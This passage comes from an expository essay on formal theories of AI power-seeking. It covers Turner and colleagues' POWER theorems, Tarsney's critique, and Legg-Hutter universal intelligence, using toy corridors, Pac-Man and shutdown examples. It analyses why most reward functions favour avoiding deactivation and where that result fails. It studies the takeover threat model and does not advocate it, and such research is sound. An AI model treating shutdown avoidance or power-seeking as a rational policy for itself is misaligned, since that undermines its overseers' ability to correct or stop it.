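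The bay and the room in the corridor share no outcomes, so we can compare them only by relabelling. If "off" and "desk" swap names, what the bay offers becomes part of what the room offers, so the room ranks higher by permuted inclusion. That ranking is only weakly convergent, as Tarsney shows with a case involving three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down ranks higher. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, an agent with the opposite preference goes down, and the two are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't change whether any agent goes up or down. Permuted interiority rules out such cases by requiring the relabelled lotteries to lie strictly inside the range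 spanned by the higher-ranked branch's lotteries. Even then, an agent may choose the lower-ranked branch if it offers what the agent wants.

Tarsney answers the objection that these results are trivial, because they define power so that more of it is bound to be useful, by pointing out that they cover several of the instrumental goals on the usual lists. A destroyed agent faces a single lottery. If it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival ranks higher because the surviving agent's options include that lottery. Free information never shrinks the range of lotteries available to an agent, since the agent can ignore what it learns. The case for money, energy and computing power is looser, because it assumes that they help with any goal.

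A bigger limitation, which Tarsney concedes, is that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely apply. The symmetry condition also faces the Dreamland objection that if each way of counting sheep is a separate outcome, a random agent will probably count sheep.

### Why no ranking is complete

Formal power gives every state a number, so it can compare any two states. Tarsney proves that no ranking can compare every pair of branches and remain even weakly convergent across all the permitted distributions. The proof works for three or more outcomes.

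In one branch, the agent can veto one of four outcomes, and each of the other three then occurs with probability 1/3. In the other branch, the agent can boost one outcome to probability 1/2, which leaves each of the other three with probability 1/6.

An easily pleased agent gives a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. With the veto, it strikes out the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1. With the boost, it raises the probability of one good outcome to 1/2 and gets 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, so it takes the veto.

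A hard-to-please agent assigns a value of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. If it uses the veto to remove one of the bad outcomes, it has a 1/3 chance of getting the good one. It chooses the boost instead, because that gives it a 1/2 chance.

A distribution that contains only easily pleased agents, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one, is symmetric. It isn't regular, but regular distributions can come as close to it as we like. So under some permitted distributions a random agent almost certainly takes the veto, and by the same reasoning, under others it almost certainly takes the boost. A complete ranking must place one branch above the other or rank them equally, and in each case its prediction is wrong under some permitted distribution.

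With independent uniform utilities, the two branches have equal formal power. The four utilities, from lowest to highest, average 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. The veto leaves the top three, which average 0.6. The boost gives 1/2 × 4/5 + 1/6 × (1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5), which is also 0.6. Tarsney mentions another measure, which takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give it, and averages the results. That comes to 31/48 for both branches. These ties summarize the averages correctly, but they would badly mislead someone trying to predict agents that were mostly easy to please. Protection against the worst outcome and access to the best one are different kinds of power, and we need to know something about an agent's goals to say which it will want.

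### Near-absolute power

The problem largely goes away when one option is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the four-outcome case, absolute power is worth 1 to both agents. The easily pleased agent gains 1/6 over the boost and nothing over the veto, while the hard-to-please agent gains 1/2 over the boost and 2/3 over the veto. No option could be worth more to any expected-utility maximiser, so we can predict that such an agent will never prefer another option, whatever the distribution of goals.

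Nobody is likely to have absolute power, which may be impossible if we divide outcomes finely enough. Tarsney's argument therefore relies on continuity, meaning that a small change in the available lotteries changes their value only slightly. This makes nearly absolute power nearly as attractive as absolute power. Suppose an agent can give any outcome a probability of 97%, with 1% for each of the others. This power is worth 0.97 to the hard-to-please agent and 0.99 to the easily pleased one. The easily pleased agent would now slightly prefer the veto, so some alternatives can be better than near-absolute power, but not by much.

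How much an agent would risk for such power still depends on its goals. Suppose each agent already has the boost and can gamble it for absolute power, with a utility of 0 if the attempt fails. The hard-to-please agent takes the gamble if the chance of success is above 1/2, while the easily pleased one requires more than 5/6. Absolute power in this sense also need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They would all go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one agent's power probably limits another's.

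Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Most expected-utility maximisers would find such power tempting, unless their prospects were already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it were very large. If future AI agents live in a world more like ours, where even the most powerful people have many rivals and seeking power means taking risks and giving up a quiet private life, the convergence results may be of little use for predicting what those agents will do.

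## Measuring what an imperfect agent can achieve, and comparing it with intelligence

Every calculation so far has assumed that the agent follows the best strategy for whatever goal it has. This gives strange results when a winning strategy exists but the agent cannot find it. Suppose a shop sells a million scratch cards, and only card 482,113 wins the jackpot. "Buy card 482,113" is an optimal policy for anyone who wants the jackpot, so by the formal definition of power, every customer can win at will. Turner and colleagues raise this objection, using a lottery ticket, in an appendix to their 2021 paper, and agree that it seems wrong to say people have this power.

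The objection applies only when the right action is already fixed and the agent doesn't know what it is. If lottery organisers draw the winning number after selling the tickets, chance is part of the dynamics, and no ticket is a better choice than any other. With a scratch card, a combination lock or a forgotten password, the agent lacks only information, which formal power assumes it has.

### The goal-to-policy function

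Turner and colleagues' repair is to replace the optimal policy with the one that a particular agent would use. They describe the agent by a goal-to-policy function, written pol. For each combination of goal and discount rate, pol gives the agent's policy, which is roughly the best one it knows. The rest of the calculation stays the same:

POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [V_pol(R)(s) − R(s)]

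where V_pol(R)(s) is the value, under the reward function R, of the policy that the agent would use for R. If pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, the result is formal power, and no agent can score higher than that. A customer who can only pick a scratch card at random now gets a millionth of the jackpot's value for the goal of winning it.

The appendix illustrates this with an agent at a junction. The agent has 10^(10^10) possible actions, half leading left and half leading right. On the left, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, one to outcome 4, and all the others to outcome 5. Suppose that the outcomes are terminal states whose rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and that γ is 1, so only the final outcome matters.

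At first the agent knows nothing about the map and acts at random, whatever its goal. Each outcome is worth 1/2 on average, so the agent scores 1/2. With some practice, it learns to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but it is very unlikely to find the two rare actions by chance. It can now pick the best of three outcomes, which is worth 3/4 on average. If it learned the whole map, it could pick the best of all five and would score 5/6.

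The junction's formal power is 5/6 throughout, because formal power ignores what the agent knows. What the agent knows can even change which direction keeps more power:

| Position | Agent acting at random | Agent that can reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | Agent that can reach all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| Left | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Going right counts as seeking power if we consider only formal power, but in practice it leaves the partly informed agent with one outcome it can reach instead of two. Turner and colleagues conclude that a limited agent can gain power either by improving its goal-to-policy function or by moving to a better position. This also resolves the earlier puzzle about the baby and the adult, because an adult may have fewer possible futures than a baby but is much better at bringing about the ones that remain.

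With these rewards, any agent whose policy ignores the goal scores 1/2, as we saw with fixed routines. A robot that always takes the shortest route to the desk, whatever anyone asks of it, may be pursuing a goal of its own, but it scores the same as a robot that tosses coins. An agent can also score below 1/2. If it knew the whole map but always chose the worst outcome for the goal it was given, it would score 1/6, the average value of the worst of five draws.

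To apply the measure to a real system, someone has to decide what counts as giving it a goal. For a navigation device, this is typing in an address; for a learning program, it might be a course of training, and for a language model, a written instruction. The same system could have a different goal-to-policy function, and therefore a different amount of power, depending on what counts as giving it a goal. The definition accepts any function from goals to policies, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

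### Universal intelligence

The power of an imperfect agent measures how well the agent does across many goals, which is close to what many people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions from psychology and computer science and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula:

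Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. It is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the agent has observed, received and done so far.
- μ is an environment, which is a similar rule for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total can never exceed 1, so they don't need a discount rate.
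- E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they want the test to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a polynomial that fits those four numbers just as well continues with 58. An agent that expected 58 would usually do badly in a test weighted this way.

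The formula has no separate term for the goal, because the environment supplies the goal through rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will notice after a while and change its guess. The player can work out the rules from its winnings, so nobody needs to explain them.

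Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. A program that just records which action has tended to bring the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in many environments. A program that plans two steps ahead does better still. In their playground example, an agent gets a small reward for every step it rests at the bottom of a slide, and nothing for climbing until it slides down. Over two steps, climbing and sliding brings about five times as much reward as resting, but a program that looks only one step ahead will rest.

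AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI. Nor can any computer calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find the complexity of every environment.

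*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimated the score by sampling. If a computer chooses a program's bits at random, it generates any particular n-bit program with probability 2^(−n), so short programs automatically count for more. Legg and Veness used a tiny programming language with eight basic symbols and ran most of their agents on 10,000 sampled environments. One bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so an agent acting at random scored zero on average. With 100,000 steps in each environment, the other agents ranked roughly as expected, from a program that ignored its observations up to MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. With fewer steps, MC-AIXI lost its advantage, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

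### From one measure to the other

| | Formal power | Power of an imperfect agent | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Dynamics, starting state, discount rate | The same, and the agent | The agent |
| Averaged | Value over reward functions | Value over reward functions | Total reward over environments, each with its own rewards (a weighted sum) |
| Maximised | The policy, separately for each goal | Nothing | Nothing |
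| Weight of each goal | Set by a chosen reward distribution | Set by a chosen reward distribution | Halves with each extra bit in the environment's description |
| Source of the goal | The calculation uses the best policy for it | An input to pol | The agent learns it from rewards |

It takes only five changes to turn universal intelligence into the power of an imperfect agent, even though universal intelligence looks like the exception in the table.

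1. Split each environment into dynamics and a reward function. Legg and Hutter put the two together for convenience, but they say that a separate goal system would be more accurate.
2. Keep only the environments that have the corridor's dynamics and start at the fork. They now differ only in their reward functions, so a sum over environments has become a sum over goals.
3. Replace the weights 2^(−K(μ)) with a reward distribution, such as independent uniform rewards.
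4. Leave out the reward at the fork, discount the later rewards and multiply them by the normalising factor from the definition of formal power. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 1, so Legg and Hutter's limit still holds.
5. Tell the agent the reward function at the start. The policy it then uses for R is pol(R).

This agent's power at the fork is the average value of pol(R) over the reward distribution. If pol(R) is the best policy for each R, this average is the fork's formal power.

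In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter themselves suggest something like the second change. They propose measuring complexity relative to background knowledge, such as Wikipedia, to make the test reflect the real world. If the background knowledge were a map of the corridor, goals in the corridor would have short descriptions and so a large weight. Other environments would still count, though, so this would achieve only part of the second change.

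### What still separates them

Formal power measures the situation an agent is in, while universal intelligence measures the agent itself. When the robot rolls into the bay and switches off for good, its formal power falls to 1/2, but its universal intelligence stays the same because that depends on how its program would do in every environment. Better software would raise the robot's universal intelligence but leave the formal power of the fork at 0.78.

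An imperfect agent's power depends on both the agent and the situation, so it can be high even if the agent has very little general ability. A robot could get the maximum score in the corridor with a short list of routes and a rule for choosing among them. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Samuel Alexander proves that no single environment is a good measure of intelligence for all the agents in Legg and Hutter's framework. Averaging over goals in one corridor is a harder test than using a single goal, but a robot that gets the maximum score there may still fail in another building.

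Telling the agent its goal makes the most difference. Suppose the robot is at the desk, γ is 0.9 and rewards are uniform. If it knows all the rewards, it goes straight to the best of the three places, and its power is 0.75. If it has to discover them, it could visit the window and the bench once each and then settle at the best place, which gives an average of 0.70. A cleverer robot could do a little better by skipping a visit when it already has a high reward. The loss from having to learn the rewards nearly disappears for a farsighted robot, because two steps of exploration hardly matter over a long future.

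But at the fork, having to learn its goal lowers the robot's score even as γ approaches 1. A robot that knows its goal can settle in the best of four places, so its score approaches 4/5. A robot that has to learn its goal can try the three places in the room, but it can learn the bay's reward only by switching itself off for good. Its best plan is therefore always to go right, which gives a score approaching 3/4, even though the bay has the highest reward for a quarter of the goals.

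The gap is even larger for goals about sequences of places. We saw that a robot at the desk scores 27/28 if every three-step sequence has its own independent value and the robot knows these values in advance. If it learns a sequence's value only after completing it, it scores 1/2 whatever it does. This resembles the "No Free Lunch" theorems, under which, roughly, no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves a result of this kind for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter answer the general objection by pointing out that their measure doesn't weight all environments equally. Simple environments count for more, so past rewards are some guide to future ones, and an agent can gain by learning.

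The weights also affect which goals matter. Independent uniform rewards treat all the states alike. Weighting by complexity favours goals that are easy to describe, so "1 at the desk and 0 elsewhere" will usually count for more than a list of six unrelated decimals. It may also favour states that have shorter descriptions on the chosen reference machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's intelligence score can depend on the reference machine. They describe an environment where the first action determines whether the agent gets the maximum reward forever or none at all. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. A suitable choice of machine can make "do nothing" score as almost the most intelligent policy, or give AIXI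 a score close to zero. Formal power has the same problem, since a reward distribution that values only being off gives the off state the maximum score.

Leike and Hutter mislead AIXI with machines they call unnatural, so their results don't show that every reasonable choice of machine gives a different ranking. Legg and Veness got similar results when they made small changes to their machine, such as using more symbols. But they tried no other machine, and researchers haven't agreed on what makes a machine natural.

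### Does a high score show goal pursuit?

Legg and Hutter's own words suggest that it does. They allow that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having an objective, but think such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. The kind they want to measure requires "an objective that it actively pursues by interacting with its environment".

The formula gives this reading some support. To score well, an agent has to change its behaviour when the rewards change and give up a small reward now for a larger one later, as on the slide. It has to do this in a great many environments. We would say that an animal that behaved this way was trying to get the treats.

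*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) makes the point more precise with a theorem. It allows negative rewards and chooses a reference machine that treats reward and punishment alike, so every environment has an equally complex twin with the sign of every reward reversed. If an agent's actions do not depend on its rewards, it loses in the twin whatever it gains by luck in the original, and its total score is 0. A positive score therefore shows that the agent responds to reward.

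AIXI, at the top of the scale, pursues a goal by definition, since it chooses every action to maximise expected reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that agents of this type seek power, partly to secure future reward and partly because they also maximise a form of empowerment. But their argument concerns agents designed as maximisers, and it does not automatically extend to every agent with a high score.

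The first argument for the other reading is that the formula covers only the rewards an agent gets, not how it chooses its actions. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and do not mind if an agent gets its score from a gigantic table of precomputed answers. Leike and Hutter use such a table in a proof. It copies AIXI's actions for a certain number of steps and then repeats a single action forever. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so with γ at 0.99, a table covering the first 1,000 steps would score within 0.00005 of AIXI. The table would not choose any action for its consequences, although whoever compiled it would have had to.

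Nobody could build a table that large, so a defender of the first reading can reply that any real system with a high score must work out the consequences of its actions. That seems likely for planning tasks, but it doesn't show what the system does without a reward to work towards.

In an environment where the reward is always 0, every agent gets the same total, so nothing an agent does there affects its score. An agent with a high score will probably still explore for a while, because in some environments the rewards start late. But the longer it goes without reward, the less weight remains on environments where reward is still to come. Eventually one agent could sit still and another could start gathering resources, with almost no difference between their scores.

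A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent will work towards a goal it receives as reward, but much weaker evidence about what it will do when nobody supplies a goal. Theorems about behaviour start from an agent that already has a goal, so applying them requires knowing what the agent pursues when it isn't given one.

An agent can also have a goal and still score low. Alexander and Hutter compare an agent that consistently minimises its rewards, and so has a negative score, to someone who gets every question wrong in a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right. Such an agent arguably wants punishment and is very good at getting it. Alexander and Hutter accept the score as a valid measure of performance, and its absolute value as a valid measure of the ability to push rewards to either extreme. Neither measure would reveal the goal of the robot that always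 heads for the desk. If it gets there past every obstacle but ignores its rewards, it scores exactly 0 on their symmetric machine, the same as a robot that moves at random.

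## Checking whether most goals favour keeping options open

Suppose an agent follows an optimal policy for a goal we don't know. Turner and colleagues prove that in some environments, the actions that keep more options open are optimal for most reward functions. They compare each reward function only with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. In a small environment, anyone can check by hand whether the theorems apply.

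### A vote among permutations

The goal of being at the desk gives a reward of 1 there and 0 in the corridor's other five states. Moving the 1 to another state gives a different goal, so there are six goals of this kind. With γ at 0.5, going right is the only optimal first move for four of them (doorway, desk, window and bench), and going left is the only optimal first move for one (off). For the sixth, being at the fork, both moves are equally good because the robot must leave the fork either way.

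The set of all permutations of a reward function is its orbit. Turner and colleagues write ≥most for a comparison that never loses such a vote:

f₁ ≥most f₂ if, for every R, the orbit of R has at least as many members with f₁ > f₂ as with f₁ < f₂

Here f₁ could be 1 when going right is optimal and 0 otherwise, and f₂ could be the same for going left. Thorstad calls the framework the Orbital Markov Model and notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on it.

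This definition of "most" differs slightly from the everyday one. A tie is enough, and goals that favour neither option don't count. But the condition has to hold in every orbit, including orbits of goals that nobody would give a robot. The corridor fails this condition at γ = 0.5, as the last row of this table shows.

| Rewards handed out | Permutations | Left, right, no preference (γ = 0.5) | Left, right, no preference (long run only) |
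|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to one state, 0 to the rest | 6 | 1, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 0 to one state, 1 to the rest | 6 | 1, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 5 |
| 0, −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 | 720 | 396, 324, 0 | 180, 540, 0 |

The room has three places to settle and the bay has only one, yet going left wins the third vote at γ = 0.5 because going right means first passing through the doorway. At this discount rate, the robot compares the reward for being off with the average of the doorway's reward and the best reward in the room. With rewards this uneven, the worse of the two dominates the average, so the robot goes right only when being off is worse than both. In the long run, the single step through the doorway stops mattering, and going right wins by three to one.

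We can also do this count with reward distributions. The off state has more power than the desk if, for example, there is a 0.9 probability that the goal is to be off and a 0.1 probability that it is to be at the desk. Assigning the same two probabilities to other pairs of states gives 30 distributions, including the original. The desk has more power in 21 of them, the off state has more in seven, and they have equal power in two.

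### Fitting the smaller set inside the larger

To find out whether one action beats another in every orbit, we can go through three steps.

1. List the futures that each action makes available. A future is a list of discounted visit counts, like the 1 for the fork, 0.9 for the doorway and 8.1 for the desk that we calculated for γ = 0.9. Some futures are never the single best choice for any goal. Alternating between the desk and the window, for example, never beats staying at the better of the two.
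2. Look for a swap that fits the smaller set inside the larger. A swap exchanges states in pairs and leaves the others alone. It must turn every future in the smaller set into one in the larger set, with exactly the same visit counts.
3. Check whether the paths rejoin, or whether some third action leads to the same places. The exact requirement differs between the theorems.

The second step of the check fails in the corridor. If the robot goes left, it spends every later step in the off state, which gives that state a count of γ/(1−γ). If it goes right, it must spend one step at the doorway, so the same total is always divided between at least two states. Exchanging states only moves whole counts from one state to another, so it can't turn the counts for going left into any of the counts for going right.

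We can fix this by adding a ramp between the fork and the bay that takes one step to cross. Going left now means spending one step on the ramp and the rest in the off state, which matches spending one step at the doorway and the rest at the desk. The swap exchanges the ramp with the doorway and the off state with the desk.

This swap proves that going right can't lose the vote. Take any goal R for which going left is strictly better, and let R* be the same goal after the swap. Under R*, a robot that goes right and stays at the desk earns exactly what going left earned under R. A robot that goes left under R* earns what going right and staying at the desk earned under R, which can't be more than the best value of going right. So

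right under R* ≥ left under R > right under R ≥ left under R*

and R* strictly favours going right. Swapping a second time restores R, so two different goals that favour the bay can't have the same partner. Every orbit therefore has at least as many goals that favour the room as goals that favour the bay.

The argument holds for every discount rate between 0 and 1 and for rewards of any size. With the ramp in place, γ at 0.5 and a seventh reward of −100,000, going right wins the uneven vote by 3,192 to 1,848. The surplus comes from goals that favour the room both before and after the swap. One such goal is being at the window, which the swap doesn't affect.

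### The four main results

F(s) is the set of futures from state s, and F(s | a) contains those that begin with action a. F_nd(s) contains only the futures that are the single best choice for some goal at some discount rate. One set "contains a copy" of another if a swap maps the second into the first. P is the probability, under a reward distribution, that an action or a set of futures is optimal. If we know the goal for certain, P is either 0 or 1.

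- Proposition 6.6 covers every γ from 0 to 1. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ). In words, a state that offers everything another offers, under different names, has at least as much power for most distributions. The desk and the off state meet this condition even without the ramp, because staying at the desk matches staying off.
- Proposition 6.9 also covers every γ from 0 to 1, and compares two actions at the same state. Suppose F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). If the agent can't return to s after a′, then a leads to at least as much power on average for most distributions. If no third action at s leads to states that the agent could reach after a or a′, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), so a is at least as likely to be optimal.
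- Theorem 6.13 covers only γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. It replaces futures with long-run futures, which record the share of time spent in each state once the early steps have stopped mattering. Let D and D′ be two sets of these. If D contains a copy of D′, and the other long-run futures worth choosing share no states with either set, then P(D) ≥most P(D′).
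- Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting place, again at γ = 1. If the agent can be sure of settling for good at x or at some other state, then P(any long-run future except staying at x) ≥most P(staying at x).

The second half of each result covers the case where the larger set has an extra useful future. The reverse comparison then fails, meaning at least one orbit gives a strict majority. For the two propositions, this half covers only discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. When every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so the orbit has a single member and the vote becomes an ordinary inequality. This is why the desk never has less power than the off state under such distributions.

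We can't chain these comparisons. One state may beat a second for most distributions, and the second may beat a third, but Turner and colleagues warn that the two majorities may contain different distributions. Even if each majority were 60%, the whole ranking might hold for as few as 20% of distributions.

Turner and colleagues also apply Proposition 6.9 to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. They suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because the robot could always break it later. A reader objected that for every goal that rewards a whole vase, a mirror-image goal rewards a broken one. Turner replied that the claim concerns only the first moment. In the smallest version, where the robot has nowhere to go and the only question is whether the vase ends up whole, the goals split evenly. If the robot instead makes two stops, and can break the vase before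 either one but never mend it, the vase can be whole at the first stop and broken at the second, but not the reverse. With five different rewards and γ close enough to 1, 90 of the 120 permutations then favour sparing the vase at first.

The results for γ = 1 apply to many more environments because they ignore differences in the first few steps, so the corridor no longer needs its ramp. Power changes continuously with γ, so a strict difference in power at γ = 1 remains at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work. In the original corridor, no discount rate below 1 guarantees the result for every orbit. However close γ is to 1, we can make the rewards uneven enough that a bad doorway outweighs everything in the room, and more of the orbit's reward functions then favour going left.

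### Shutdown and Pac-Man

If a robot maximises its average reward, only the place where it settles matters. In the corridor, it can settle in the off state or at the desk, the window or the bench. Corollary 6.14 therefore shows that most reward functions favour settling somewhere other than the off state. The robot can reach those other places only by going right, so most reward functions favour going right. If all six rewards are different, the off state has the highest reward of the four resting places in 180 of the 720 permutations.

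The corollary applies to the desk as much as to shutdown, since three quarters of those permutations also favour settling somewhere other than the desk. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. For most reward functions, it won't stay there, but it may well pass through. Shutdown differs only because the robot can't leave it once it has entered, so a robot whose best resting place is elsewhere has to avoid shutdown entirely.

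The corollary guarantees only that the goals favouring shutdown don't outnumber the rest. The limit is stricter in a world like the corridor, where the best long-run plan is always to settle in one place. If there are n other places, swapping shutdown with any one of them turns the goals that favour shutdown into an equally large group that favours that place. These groups don't overlap, so at most 1/(n+1) of any orbit can strictly favour shutdown. With 99 alternatives, that is at most one goal in a hundred. This bound depends on the model having only one shutdown state, as the Dreamland example showed.

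Turner and colleagues apply the same corollary to the video game Pac-Man. They keep the rules of movement but discard the score, so the goal can be any reward function over the game's states. In their example, a ghost on the left is about to catch the player. Going left leads to a permanent "game over" state that shows the final position of everything on the screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run futures. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left, even though hardly any resemble the game's real scoring.

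This result is easy to overinterpret. Each "game over" state shows a different final position, so some of the thousands of alternatives are deaths that happen later, elsewhere in the maze. A player who wants to see one particular final screen has a reason to survive for now, but only so that they can die in the position it shows. The corollary covers this goal as well as the goals of players who never want to be caught.

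### When seeking power is a detour

Formal power is average optimal value, but this doesn't make it true by definition that optimal agents tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is usually not optimal.

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives an everyday version of the example, which Turner credits to Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper. A school leaver can learn a trade or go to college. The trade is a career in itself, and someone who has learned it can still go to college later. College leads to either of two other careers, but not back to the trade. The rewards are independent uniform draws, and the school leaver is very patient.

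| First step | Careers still available | Formal power | Probability that it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the trade | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Go to college | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Learning the trade has more power because it keeps all three careers open, including the two that require college. But it is the best first step only if the trade is the best of the three careers, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the school leaver should go straight to college, because learning the trade first would only delay a better career.

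The third step of the check would have revealed the problem, because the two paths rejoin at college. Theorem 6.13 still correctly predicts where people end up, since a college career is best for two thirds of goals. But it doesn't predict their first step, because the college careers are available either way. We can draw a conclusion about the first step only if the two actions lead to separate sets of long-run futures. Shutdown meets this requirement automatically, because an agent that is off for good can't return to the other path.

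Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, had found a flaw in how Turner interpreted an earlier theorem. Turner had been looking for a result showing that agents head for the most powerful states, wherever they start. The example rules that out, since a powerful state can be too far out of the way to be worth visiting. Turner concluded that we can't say where optimal policies tend to go without specifying where they start.

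### Reversible moves, loops and chance

Turner has argued at length with readers online about which environments the theorems cover. Much of the dispute is about the informal summary, "agents prefer actions that leave more options", which omits the second and third steps of the check.

When an agent can stay where it is without losing its other options, most goals may still favour moving on. Suppose a car is on a one-way street with five parking spaces, the last of them in a scrapyard that it can never leave. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the first space has a power of 5/6 and the second has 4/5. Staying put keeps more power, yet four fifths of goals favour driving on, because the best space is further down the street. A critic offered a street like this as a counterexample. Turner answered that Theorem 6.13 correctly predicts that most goals don't end in the final state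 and that most favour driving on from the first space. The link between power and optimal action fails here because it requires the two moves to lead to separate long-run futures, and these futures overlap. Turner and the critic are both right about the mathematics, but someone who had read only the informal summary would expect the car to stay in the first space, and Turner agreed that the conditions needed a clearer explanation.

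Loops cause a different problem. Suppose a guard must choose between two jobs. One is an endless patrol through three rooms, and the other lets the guard settle in either of two offices. The office job offers two long-run futures worth choosing, while the patrol offers one. But no swap can turn a third of the time in each of three rooms into all of the time in one office, so Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply to these two sets. Its conclusion is also false here. If the reward is 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, three permutations put the 1 on the patrol and two put it in an office, so more permutations favour the patrol even though it has fewer options.

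Chance can also break the match. In the corridor, suppose a robot going right has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently in the doorway. It can still reach the resting place in the bay with certainty, but it has at most a 99% chance of reaching any one resting place in the room. Swapping outcomes can't turn a probability of 1 into probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so we can no longer use the long-run results to tell which direction most goals favour. Pac-Man has the same problem if the ghosts move at random, because the player can't be sure of reaching any particular final screen. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy.

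Turner answers that an environment with almost the right symmetry should almost obey the theorems, and the breakdown example partly supports this. With independent uniform rewards, going left is optimal for 25.25% of goals, compared with 25% when the doorway is safe. But Turner sketched the argument for uniform rewards, and it doesn't extend to every orbit. If the rewards are 0, −1, −1,000, −1,000,000 and so on, a one per cent risk of a terrible breakdown can outweigh anything in the room. The bay is then optimal for 55% of the goals in the orbit, and the room for 45%. A small irregularity can therefore change the result for goals with extreme stakes, even though it hardly matters when the stakes are moderate.

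### What the theorems count

In the abstract of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner writes that "most reward functions have optimal policies which avoid deactivation", but in the introduction "most reward functions" becomes "the vast majority of objective functions". The theorems guarantee only that, in each orbit, the goals that strictly favour shutdown don't outnumber those that strictly favour something else. A larger majority depends on the agent's environment giving it many alternatives to shutdown. In a discussion of Bostrom's thesis on the website turntrout, Turner similarly warns that the danger from power-seeking isn't automatic and depends partly on the structure of the agent's environment.

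The vote also doesn't measure how much power is at stake. A goal counts the same whether it favours keeping one extra option open or taking control on a large scale. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A majority can't establish this, because the vote counts which action is best for each goal, not how much power the agent would seek.

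Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments that pass the check, the option-preserving action is optimal for at least as many permutations of any goal as the alternative is. They state in their conclusion that they haven't proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. The count includes only policies that are optimal for some reward function, so it excludes a system that could achieve many goals but isn't pursuing any.

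## Replacing optimality with the ability to be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli could drop the optimality requirement because the 2021 argument barely depends on it. The argument works whenever permuting the inputs to a decision moves the choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. They call a decision procedure with this property retargetable.

The word "retargetable" comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*. A robot carrying a vase to one spot will carry it to another if someone changes a few entries in its memory. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also ends up somewhere predictable, but no small change to the ball will send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli's formal definition is looser than Flint's and covers some procedures that nobody could redirect.

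### Three endings for Pac-Man

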